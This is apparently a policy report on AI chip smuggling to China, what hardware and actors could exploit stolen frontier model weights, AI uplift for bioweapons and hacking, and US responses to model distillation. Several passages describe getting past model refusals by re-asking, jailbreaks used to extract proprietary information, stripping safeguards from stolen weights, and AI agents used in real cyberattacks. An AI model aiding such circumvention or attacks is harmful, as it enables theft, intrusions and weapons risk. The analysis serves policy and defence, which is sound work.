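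The estimate of total smuggling also depends heavily on how much goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It had little direct evidence, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases actually reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25%, and 2 million at 10%.

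The documented cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that, Super Micro with 141,000 and Megaspeed with 111,000. Both figures could be too high. The Super Micro figure counts all $2.5 billion of servers in that case, but prosecutors specifically say that $510 million worth went to China, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia now says it has found nearly all of Megaspeed's missing chips. If Nvidia is right and only the $510 million counts, the documented total falls to about 60,000, less than a tenth of Epoch's central estimate.

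That is a deliberately harsh reading. The indictment also says that most of the Southeast Asian company's servers went to China, and Epoch's model already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing. More allegations have appeared since April. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, though some of those chips may belong to cases Epoch already counted.

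There is strong evidence that smugglers have moved tens of thousands of chips, and fairly good evidence that they have moved hundreds of thousands. The estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute is reasonable, but it rests mostly on an assumption about undetected cases. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of the AI compute Chinese companies use.

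### Why enforcement misses so much

Export controls rely heavily on paperwork in which buyers certify where the chips will go, and someone has to check it. Nvidia mostly sells to computer makers, who sell servers to data centres and cloud companies, who may sell or rent them to others. Huang told the senators that the leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. This describes the supply chain fairly, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia made a company as new and obscure as Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

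Physical inspections are a better check, but replicas like those allegedly used here can fool both a seller's auditors and government inspectors. Switching on a few servers chosen at random would have exposed them. Inspectors also need to arrive with little warning, since the brokers allegedly had time to prepare the warehouse. The US government relies on companies for some of this work. It asked Nvidia to audit Megaspeed, although Nvidia had sold Megaspeed chips and had an obvious interest in finding them there.

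Officials can make some checks without visiting a site. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Grunewald calculates that its $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official with a list of large orders and a list of data centres could have asked OBON where it planned to install the servers.

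Investigations also move more slowly than the trade. American authorities began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and the first indictment to link it to smuggling came at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, a smuggler who resold $510 million of servers at one and a half times the manufacturer's price would make about $255 million before expenses. The 30-year maximum sentence may deter an executive in California, but it does much less to deter a financier in China whom American police cannot arrest.

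C4ADS recommends stricter checks on middlemen and closer cooperation with governments in Southeast Asia. Washington now requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which should help because officials can ask questions before the chips leave. BIS must also examine many more applications, most of them presumably from honest buyers.

### Could a chip show where it is?

Some members of Congress want chips to have features that help enforce export controls. In one version, a trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres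 of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen, but a slow one proves very little because the network may just be busy. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that it never replies. An inspector with a list of chips that had stopped replying would still know where to look first.

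The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. In mid-November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The requirement would apply within a year of the act becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version does not require location signals. The Commerce Department could instead choose "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance and might give smugglers time to put replicas in place of diverted chips.

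The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. This strongly suggests that location checks are possible, though a check that a smuggler cannot fool is harder to build than software that helps a willing customer.

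Huang has also long argued that the controls themselves push Chinese customers towards domestic chips and so strengthen Nvidia's competitors. Some evidence supports this. Huawei said in September that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model on Huawei's chips. But an analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP that Chinese developers were still training their models on advanced Nvidia chips. Buyers would probably not pay smugglers' prices for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were as good.

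Location checks would also not prevent rental, because a company in Shenzhen can remotely use a chip that stays in Malaysia, where it is allowed to be. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This requirement could make a smuggled chip nearly worthless. It would also give foreign customers a new reason to buy from Huawei, since they would have to trust whoever issued the licences not to cut them off.

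## Which states and groups could make use of a stolen model?

To use a stolen model, a state or group must first steal the weights or buy them from someone who has. It then needs chips to run the model, people who can get it working and adapt it, and a use valuable enough to justify the risk of discovery. The requirements depend on the use. A gang that wants help with one break-in needs a couple of servers, while a government that wants tens of thousands of digital workers needs a large data centre.

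### How much hardware a stolen model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' own memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of these chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the holder needs two servers, with 16 chips in total. That leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide to running a Chinese open-weight model of this size, also gives 16 chips as the smallest workable set-up.

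Dividing a model's size by the memory on each chip can underestimate how many chips it needs. Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes, which should fit on 20 H100s. But the software has to split the model evenly among the chips, and *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), from the cloud company Hyperstack, explains that 32 is the only number that works. Hyperstack had the model answering questions eleven minutes after launch, on chips that rent for $64 an hour in total. Newer chips have more memory, and AMD fitted the same model on eight of its own.

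At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip per hour, the 16 chips for a one-terabyte model would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, but it could not run many agents on long tasks at once. Hyperstack's server accepted up to 49 requests at a time, which shared about 140,000 tokens of context. That is enough for dozens of short conversations, or for one agent that has read a lot of code.

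A skilled operator could manage with fewer chips. Suppose each 16-chip copy could serve ten agents at once. Running 30,000 agents would then take 3,000 copies, or 48,000 chips. Renting the chips would cost about $840 million a year, and they would draw around 60 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few organisations have that many chips to spare, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

| What the holder wants to do | 80-gigabyte chips needed | Who could manage it |
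|---|---|---|
| Sell the file, publish it or demand a ransom for it | None | Anyone who has it |
| Run one copy in private | 16 | A criminal gang, a small state, most technology companies |
| Run 30,000 agents | About 48,000 | The United States, China, the largest technology companies, perhaps a Gulf state |
| Train a successor | Tens or hundreds of thousands, for weeks or months | The United States, China and a few companies |

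A thief with no chips (the first row) could still post the weights online, and from then on any group with two servers could run the model.

Finding skilled engineers is probably a smaller obstacle than getting chips. Hyperstack got Kimi K3 running the day after Moonshot published it, with help from a suitable configuration that the makers of a free program for running models had already published. A stolen model would come without such a configuration, so the thief's engineers would have to match the weights to the right architecture and write or adapt the software. A small, capable team could probably do this.

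Removing the safeguards is easier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in mid-2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

### Which states have the means and the motive

China comes closest to having everything it would need. Its hackers are very capable. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had got deep into several US telephone companies. If estimates of smuggling are about right, China also had chips equal to nearly two million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could find the equivalent of 48,000 H100s for an important stolen model.

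There is good evidence that Chinese military researchers want the capabilities of American models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence. Reuters worked on the review with the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). In November Reuters followed with a review of more than 300 documents, including company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the November report, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using outputs from American models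 to make up for the shortage of chips.

Papers and patents show what researchers tried, and they often exaggerate how useful the result will be. They do not show that any Chinese military unit relies on a distilled model. The researchers also worked from the models' answers, not stolen weights. Still, an institution willing to train a weapons system on Claude's answers would be unlikely to turn down Claude's weights.

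China's main reason to hesitate to steal a model is that it may not gain much. Its own companies are only months behind the American leaders, so a model already on sale would save it little time. Training methods and unreleased models would be worth more, and China is one of the few countries with enough chips to build on them.

Russia has skilled hackers but few advanced chips. Microsoft and the US government say its foreign intelligence service carried out the break-in to Microsoft's email that became public in January 2024. No Russian developer has a model near the frontier, and Western export controls have blocked lawful sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022. Russia could certainly find the hardware to run dozens of copies of a stolen model, which would be enough for espionage or sabotage. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen, Alibaba's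 open-weight model, to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. Qwen is much weaker than a stolen frontier model would be, but it is free and the hackers ran no risk to get it.

North Korea has shown that it can steal on a very large scale. In late October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The hackers then spent days moving the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions, while the agencies urged the industry to block them. American agencies regard such thefts as a major source of funds for North Korea's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

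The theft is evidence that North Korea has two things a model thief needs, the ability to break in and money. Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop, and an engineer's laptop would be an obvious way into an AI company too. Renting 16 chips for a year at Hyperstack's price would cost about $280,000, less than one part in 20,000 of what the hackers took. Even if laundering used up half the haul and smugglers charged double, North Korea could buy chips equal to roughly 90,000 H100s. It would struggle to run them at home, because they would need more than 60 megawatts and the country has chronic power shortages. Someone would also probably notice such large shipments.

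North Korea also has people who could become insiders. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean technology workers had used false identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. There is no public evidence that any of them tried to steal model weights. Cryptocurrency is the better target for now, since the regime can spend it and has years of practice at stealing it. A model might become the better target if it would make later thefts easier.

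Iran has capable hackers, though less capable than Russia's or China's, and sanctions have kept it from building up much compute. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state-linked hackers did, for work such as researching targets and writing deceptive emails. This shows that they want to use AI, though mostly for help that an ordinary account provides. Iran's most likely way to get stolen weights would be to receive them from another state or download them after a leak.

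The Gulf states can buy enough chips to run a stolen model at scale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Emirates have also hired hackers from abroad. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military employees settled criminal charges over hacking for an Emirati company. But the Gulf's AI plans depend on American licences, and a government caught with stolen weights could lose its supply of chips. It has little reason to take that risk while American companies are eager to sell to it. A more realistic danger is that somebody else rents chips in the Gulf under a false name and runs a stolen model there.

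Much the same applies to American allies such as Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Several have excellent intelligence services, and all can buy access to most frontier models. Some get more access than ordinary customers. Britain's AISI, for example, had tested Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Allies would have a stronger motive to steal a model if Washington or the companies began to keep the best ones for themselves. They would then have to weigh the model's value against the damage to their relations with the United States, which protects them.

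### Criminals, terrorists and companies

Criminal groups could run a stolen model but would rarely need one while cheap accounts and open-weight models serve them well enough. Only the most capable gangs have much chance of stealing one from a well-defended AI company. A gang that did get the weights might do better to demand a ransom from the developer, which would require no chips. Criminals already extort companies over stolen files, but the weights would be much more valuable, and the developer could not check that the gang had deleted its copy.

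Terrorists are the least likely to steal a frontier model themselves, but they might use one that leaked. A group planning a single attack needs advice, which one copy could provide, and threats of sanctions or prosecution may not deter people who are prepared to die. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a serious programme to make biological weapons, but the anthrax it released in Tokyo came from a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a knowledgeable adviser might have pointed out. The cult later killed people with nerve gas, so a determined group can do harm without good advice.

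A rival AI company could get more out of a stolen model than almost anyone else, because it already has chips, engineers and customers. It could train a new model on the stolen one's outputs, a method called distillation, and sell the new model as its own work. With Claude's weights, for example, it would get the token probabilities and hidden reasoning that distillation through an API does not provide. Selling the stolen model itself under a new name would be riskier, because outsiders could detect the copy by comparing the two models' answers.

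Using a stolen model is riskier for a company than for a spy agency. Dozens of employees would probably learn where the model came from, and any of them could tell a competitor or a newspaper. An American company could face ruinous lawsuits, and its managers could go to prison. A Chinese company has less to fear from American courts, but could lose its foreign customers and access to the chips it rents abroad. Distillation would give a company part of the same benefit and be much easier to excuse.

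### What theft adds to a free download

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, so a thief gains only the abilities those models lack. Several groups have measured, in months, how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

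Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives separate estimates for general ability and hacking.

| Source | What it measures | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best model from any country | December 2026 | About 3 months |
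| Raschka | General ability, best American model | December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap between open and closed models may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions it has seen, so public tests can overstate its ability. All of these estimates also count from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have had it for months.

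It is also unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI found that they lagged by six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. But Epoch AI put their general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Anthropic accuses some of the companies that publish these models, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying Claude. If the accusations are true, part of what they copied is now free to everyone, including North Korea.

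A stolen copy starts losing its advantage immediately, because the thief gets no updates while everyone else's models improve. Suppose a thief targets a newly released model that hacks as well as open models will in six months. Copying one terabyte at a capped rate of 1 megabit per second takes 93 days. If the thief's engineers need another month to get the model running, about two months of the lead remain. If the developer had meant to keep the model private for another six months, the remaining lead would be about eight months. Only a holder who can train a successor can keep the lead for longer, which again means China or a large company.

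Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, because developers find ways to use less computation and chips improve. Suppose the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $300 million to train today would cost about $11 million in three years and just over $1 million in five, so many more groups could build their own. Running models gets cheaper too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved, and found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

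Through theft, the holder mostly gets an ability sooner than it otherwise would. Whether that matters depends on what the holder wants the ability for. A company loses its commercial advantage as soon as rivals catch up. But a model that can break into a hospital's network remains just as dangerous until the hospital repairs its systems, even if better models exist, and an attacker who has the model early can strike before then. Some researchers call the time available for such repairs an adaptation buffer.

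### Could a stolen model help someone make a biological weapon?

The best experiment on this question is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make does not cause disease.

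Hardly anyone completed the three core tasks, just four people with AI and five without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

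The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is a weak result because so few participants finished. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the odds of success. The result does make an enormous effect unlikely, such as one that would turn most beginners into competent virologists.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where they had gone wrong. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials for a task that involved assembling pieces of DNA. Only 12 completed it, so poor lab technique looked like the main problem. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Many of the rest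 had failed at a step that a computer could have done for them, and the models had often given wrong advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests that repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result.

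Other research supports the same conclusion, but it tested computer-based work rather than hands-on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with the internet alone. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on work that combines biology and programming, and the leading models matched or beat human experts. One older model also wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot successfully join pieces of DNA. An attacker with access to such a robot would need less manual skill.

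Developers have since tested stronger models, but with less conclusive methods. Before releasing its Beam model, the American company Reflection compared it with Kimi K3 by asking a small number of people to plan how they would reconstruct a dangerous virus. The test involved no laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because a small, inconclusive trial cannot rule out that a model helps, and comparing two models does not show how much either adds to a search engine.

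None of these studies tested exactly what a thief would have. Hong and colleagues used the companies' ordinary models with the safety filters switched off. A stolen model would lack those filters too, but someone with the weights could also train out the remaining refusals and then train the model further on virology. The participants were also beginners, and the biosecurity review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. On the other hand, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to get without attracting attention. The trial is fairly reassuring about a beginner with a stolen model from mid-2025, but much less so about a trained biologist with one from late 2026.

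### How much would a stolen model add to hacking?

The evidence on hacking is more direct, because researchers can safely let a model attack a test network and criminals have already used AI against real ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the same tool against about 30 targets, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of those attacks succeeded, but Anthropic's safeguards had not stopped them in time. Anthropic was able to detect both operations and close the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running Claude on their own machines.

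Open-weight models are good enough for some of this work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox web browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed just one click from the victim.

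These models have been less good at carrying out a whole attack alone. AISI built a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested, kept pace with a leading Claude model until step 11 and then stalled. The network had no defenders watching it, so a real one could be harder to attack.

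A stolen frontier model therefore gives a real but temporary advantage. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match them as quickly as usual. A gang that had stolen Mythos that month could have attacked targets that no free model could handle.

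## How have governments answered the copying of AI models so far?

Governments have mainly answered with accusations, warnings and draft laws. The United States has done the most, since its companies make most of the models worth copying. It has imposed sanctions over stolen AI documents and cut Chinese developers off from many chips, but by early December 2026 it had announced no sanctions or criminal charges against any company for distillation.

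### NSTM-4 and what followed

The main statement of American policy is NSTM-4, a memorandum that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent to the heads of government departments on 23 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running coordinated campaigns to extract the abilities of American frontier models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information (quoted in Asia Times). He also wrote that copying let them remove a model's security protections and the mechanisms that keep it "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (ASIS International).

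The memorandum commits the administration to do four things, which Just Security sets out:

- share intelligence with American AI companies about who is copying their models and how
- help the companies coordinate their defences with one another
- work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The first three would make copying harder, which is deterrence by denial. Only the fourth concerns punishment, and it includes no specific penalties. IAPS urged the White House to add some.

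The State Department acted first, reportedly telling diplomats on 24 April to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sending a formal message to Beijing. In his June national security memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump told officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with "willing" companies to protect frontier models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The NSA, CISA and the FBI published some of the promised intelligence and advice in their September advisory.

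*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House announced in October. The bill would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on stopping distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that developers of open models rely on.

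Coordination between companies has been harder, because competitors who agree on which customers to refuse can look like a cartel. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed. An article in Just Security argues that the law would probably permit a narrow exchange, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks, but expects cautious company lawyers to delay it anyway. The government could remedy this fairly easily. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that removed the same worry about sharing cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote the position into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for guidance on distillation.

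### The tools for punishing copiers

The government already has several ways to impose costs on a foreign company. They reach different people, and most need no new law.

| Tool | Whom it can reach | Use over the copying of AI models, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Foreign companies that need American goods, software or technology | None announced over distillation |
| Blocking sanctions under emergency powers | Foreign companies with property in the United States or dealings with Americans | None announced |
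| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | Foreign thieves and those who benefit from the theft | Five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding |
| Trade-secret prosecution | People whom American police can arrest | Ding, over documents; nobody over distillation |
| Limits on Chinese models in the American market | American users and sellers | Bans on government devices, mainly over data security |

The usual first step is to add a company to the Entity List. Officials from several departments vote on each addition, and the Commerce Department publishes the names of those added. Suppliers then need a licence to sell the company American products covered by the export rules, and the licence is hard to get. The rule also applies to foreign dealers reselling American products, so a company cannot escape it just by buying from a dealer in Malaysia.

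A vote does not always lead to a listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the officials approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. As of June 2026 the administration had not listed them, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek included its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, which would justify a listing even if the company had never copied anything.

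Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing has limited effect on copying. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, over alleged help to the Chinese military. Anthropic says that a year and a half later Zhipu was distilling Claude, and a company that opens accounts under false names has no reason to care whether it is listed. The listing did not keep Zhipu from building a strong model either. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China says that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

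Blocking sanctions would hurt more. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The government can then freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks tend to comply too, because they need access to dollars. A Chinese developer that sells its models around the world could lose payments, cloud hosting and licensing deals.

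Sanctions would also hurt some American companies. Just Security warns that sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on a Chinese company's open-weight models. Such a firm may have downloaded the model for free and never dealt with the developer. The problem would affect well-known companies as well as obscure start-ups, as the House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool about their use of Chinese models.

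The United States has imposed sanctions over stolen AI secrets once, under a different law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The act, in force since January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the State Department applied it to five entities linked to Ding, the former Google engineer. They were the company he had founded; MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given his company its first funding in exchange for a stake; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus.

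OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the Treasury's notice, freezes the incubator funds' American property, forbids nearly all transactions with them except imports of goods, and bars Americans from investing significant sums in them. An incubator that wants to raise foreign money has a lot to lose. The State Department did not have to prove its case in court. A jury had convicted Ding of economic espionage, but a judge then threw out those counts. The case concerned documents copied from Google's network, so it does not settle whether officials could use the same law against someone who copied a model by asking it questions.

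Criminal prosecution reaches the fewest people. Police could arrest Ding because he worked in the United States, but most of the staff who allegedly ran the distillation campaigns work in China, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

American restrictions on Chinese models have so far had little to do with copying. In early 2025 Texas, New York and several federal agencies barred DeepSeek from government devices, mainly because they worried about where users' data would go. Australia and Taiwan did the same, and Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

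The House committees want to go further, and they compare the problem to the one posed by Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the two companies' telecoms equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The November report's recommendations, which are not binding, are to find out which models American organisations are running, support American alternatives and penalise those who extract models' abilities. The committees acknowledge that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, since anyone can download it, rename it and put it inside another product.

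### The bill in Congress

The bill aimed most directly at copying is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans from Michigan, introduced it in the House on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to IAPS, and it could become part of the annual defence bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

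The text as introduced covers only closed models owned by Americans, so nobody could break it by distilling the models that OpenAI gives away. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the copier does at least one of three things:

- gets round access controls, identity checks or regional blocks
- uses false or unauthorised credentials
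- breaks terms of use that specifically forbid training other models on the answers

Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the pattern of requests, such as their volume or the coordinated use of many accounts. The bill also covers sellers who knowingly give Chinese or Russian companies access they could not otherwise get, as many transfer stations do. It exempts services that only hide people's locations so that they can speak and read freely online.

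If the bill passed, the State Department would have 180 days to identify who had carried out such attacks. It would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days of passage, a committee of officials would vote on adding attackers to the Entity List. The president could also choose to impose blocking sanctions.

The required vote is weaker than it looks, at least in this version, because it concerns only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the vote must take place within the next 30, so a company could avoid it by pausing its distillation for a month. The optional sanctions also cover earlier attacks, and the Commerce Department can already list a company without any new law.

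Another problem is that the bill's third test lets AI companies help decide who counts as an attacker. A doctoral student in Paris who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, against the provider's terms, would fit the definition. The bill treats any foreigner who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern", not only those from China or Russia. It protects research that the terms allow, but a company can change its terms at any time. Officials would probably ignore the student, but a university's lawyers might still discourage such research, including studies of whether the models are safe.

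Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants it changed so it does not discourage legitimate research. Other industry groups worry that cloud companies would have to check their customers extensively.

### Does distillation break any existing law?

Distilling a closed model usually breaches the developer's terms of use, so the developer can sue. But an American judgment is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. It is less clear that distillation breaks any other law.

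Copyright law gives developers little protection against copying. American courts require a human author, so a developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers. The federal anti-hacking law is not much more useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer system does not break that law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. The ruling less clearly protects a company that returns under a false name after a ban.

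Trade-secret law gives both sides an argument. It allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, and distillation resembles that. But it also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and the campaigns depended on false identities. Ordinary answers are hardly secret, since any customer can buy them, but a model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify because developers deliberately withhold it. A prosecutor's best test case would therefore be a campaign that used fake accounts to extract hidden reasoning. A fraud charge might also work.

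It is unclear whether distillation is illegal. China's commerce ministry says the American charges have no legal basis, but that goes too far, because lying to get round a block matters legally. The bill would let officials sanction a company for distillation without a court first deciding that question.

### Why Washington has held back

Trade with China is the most obvious reason for the United States to hesitate over punishing DeepSeek. Kratsios issued NSTM-4 three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping on 14 May, as The Next Web noted. In 2025 China retaliated against American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. An administration that wants a trade deal has to weigh punishing DeepSeek against the risk of new export restrictions.

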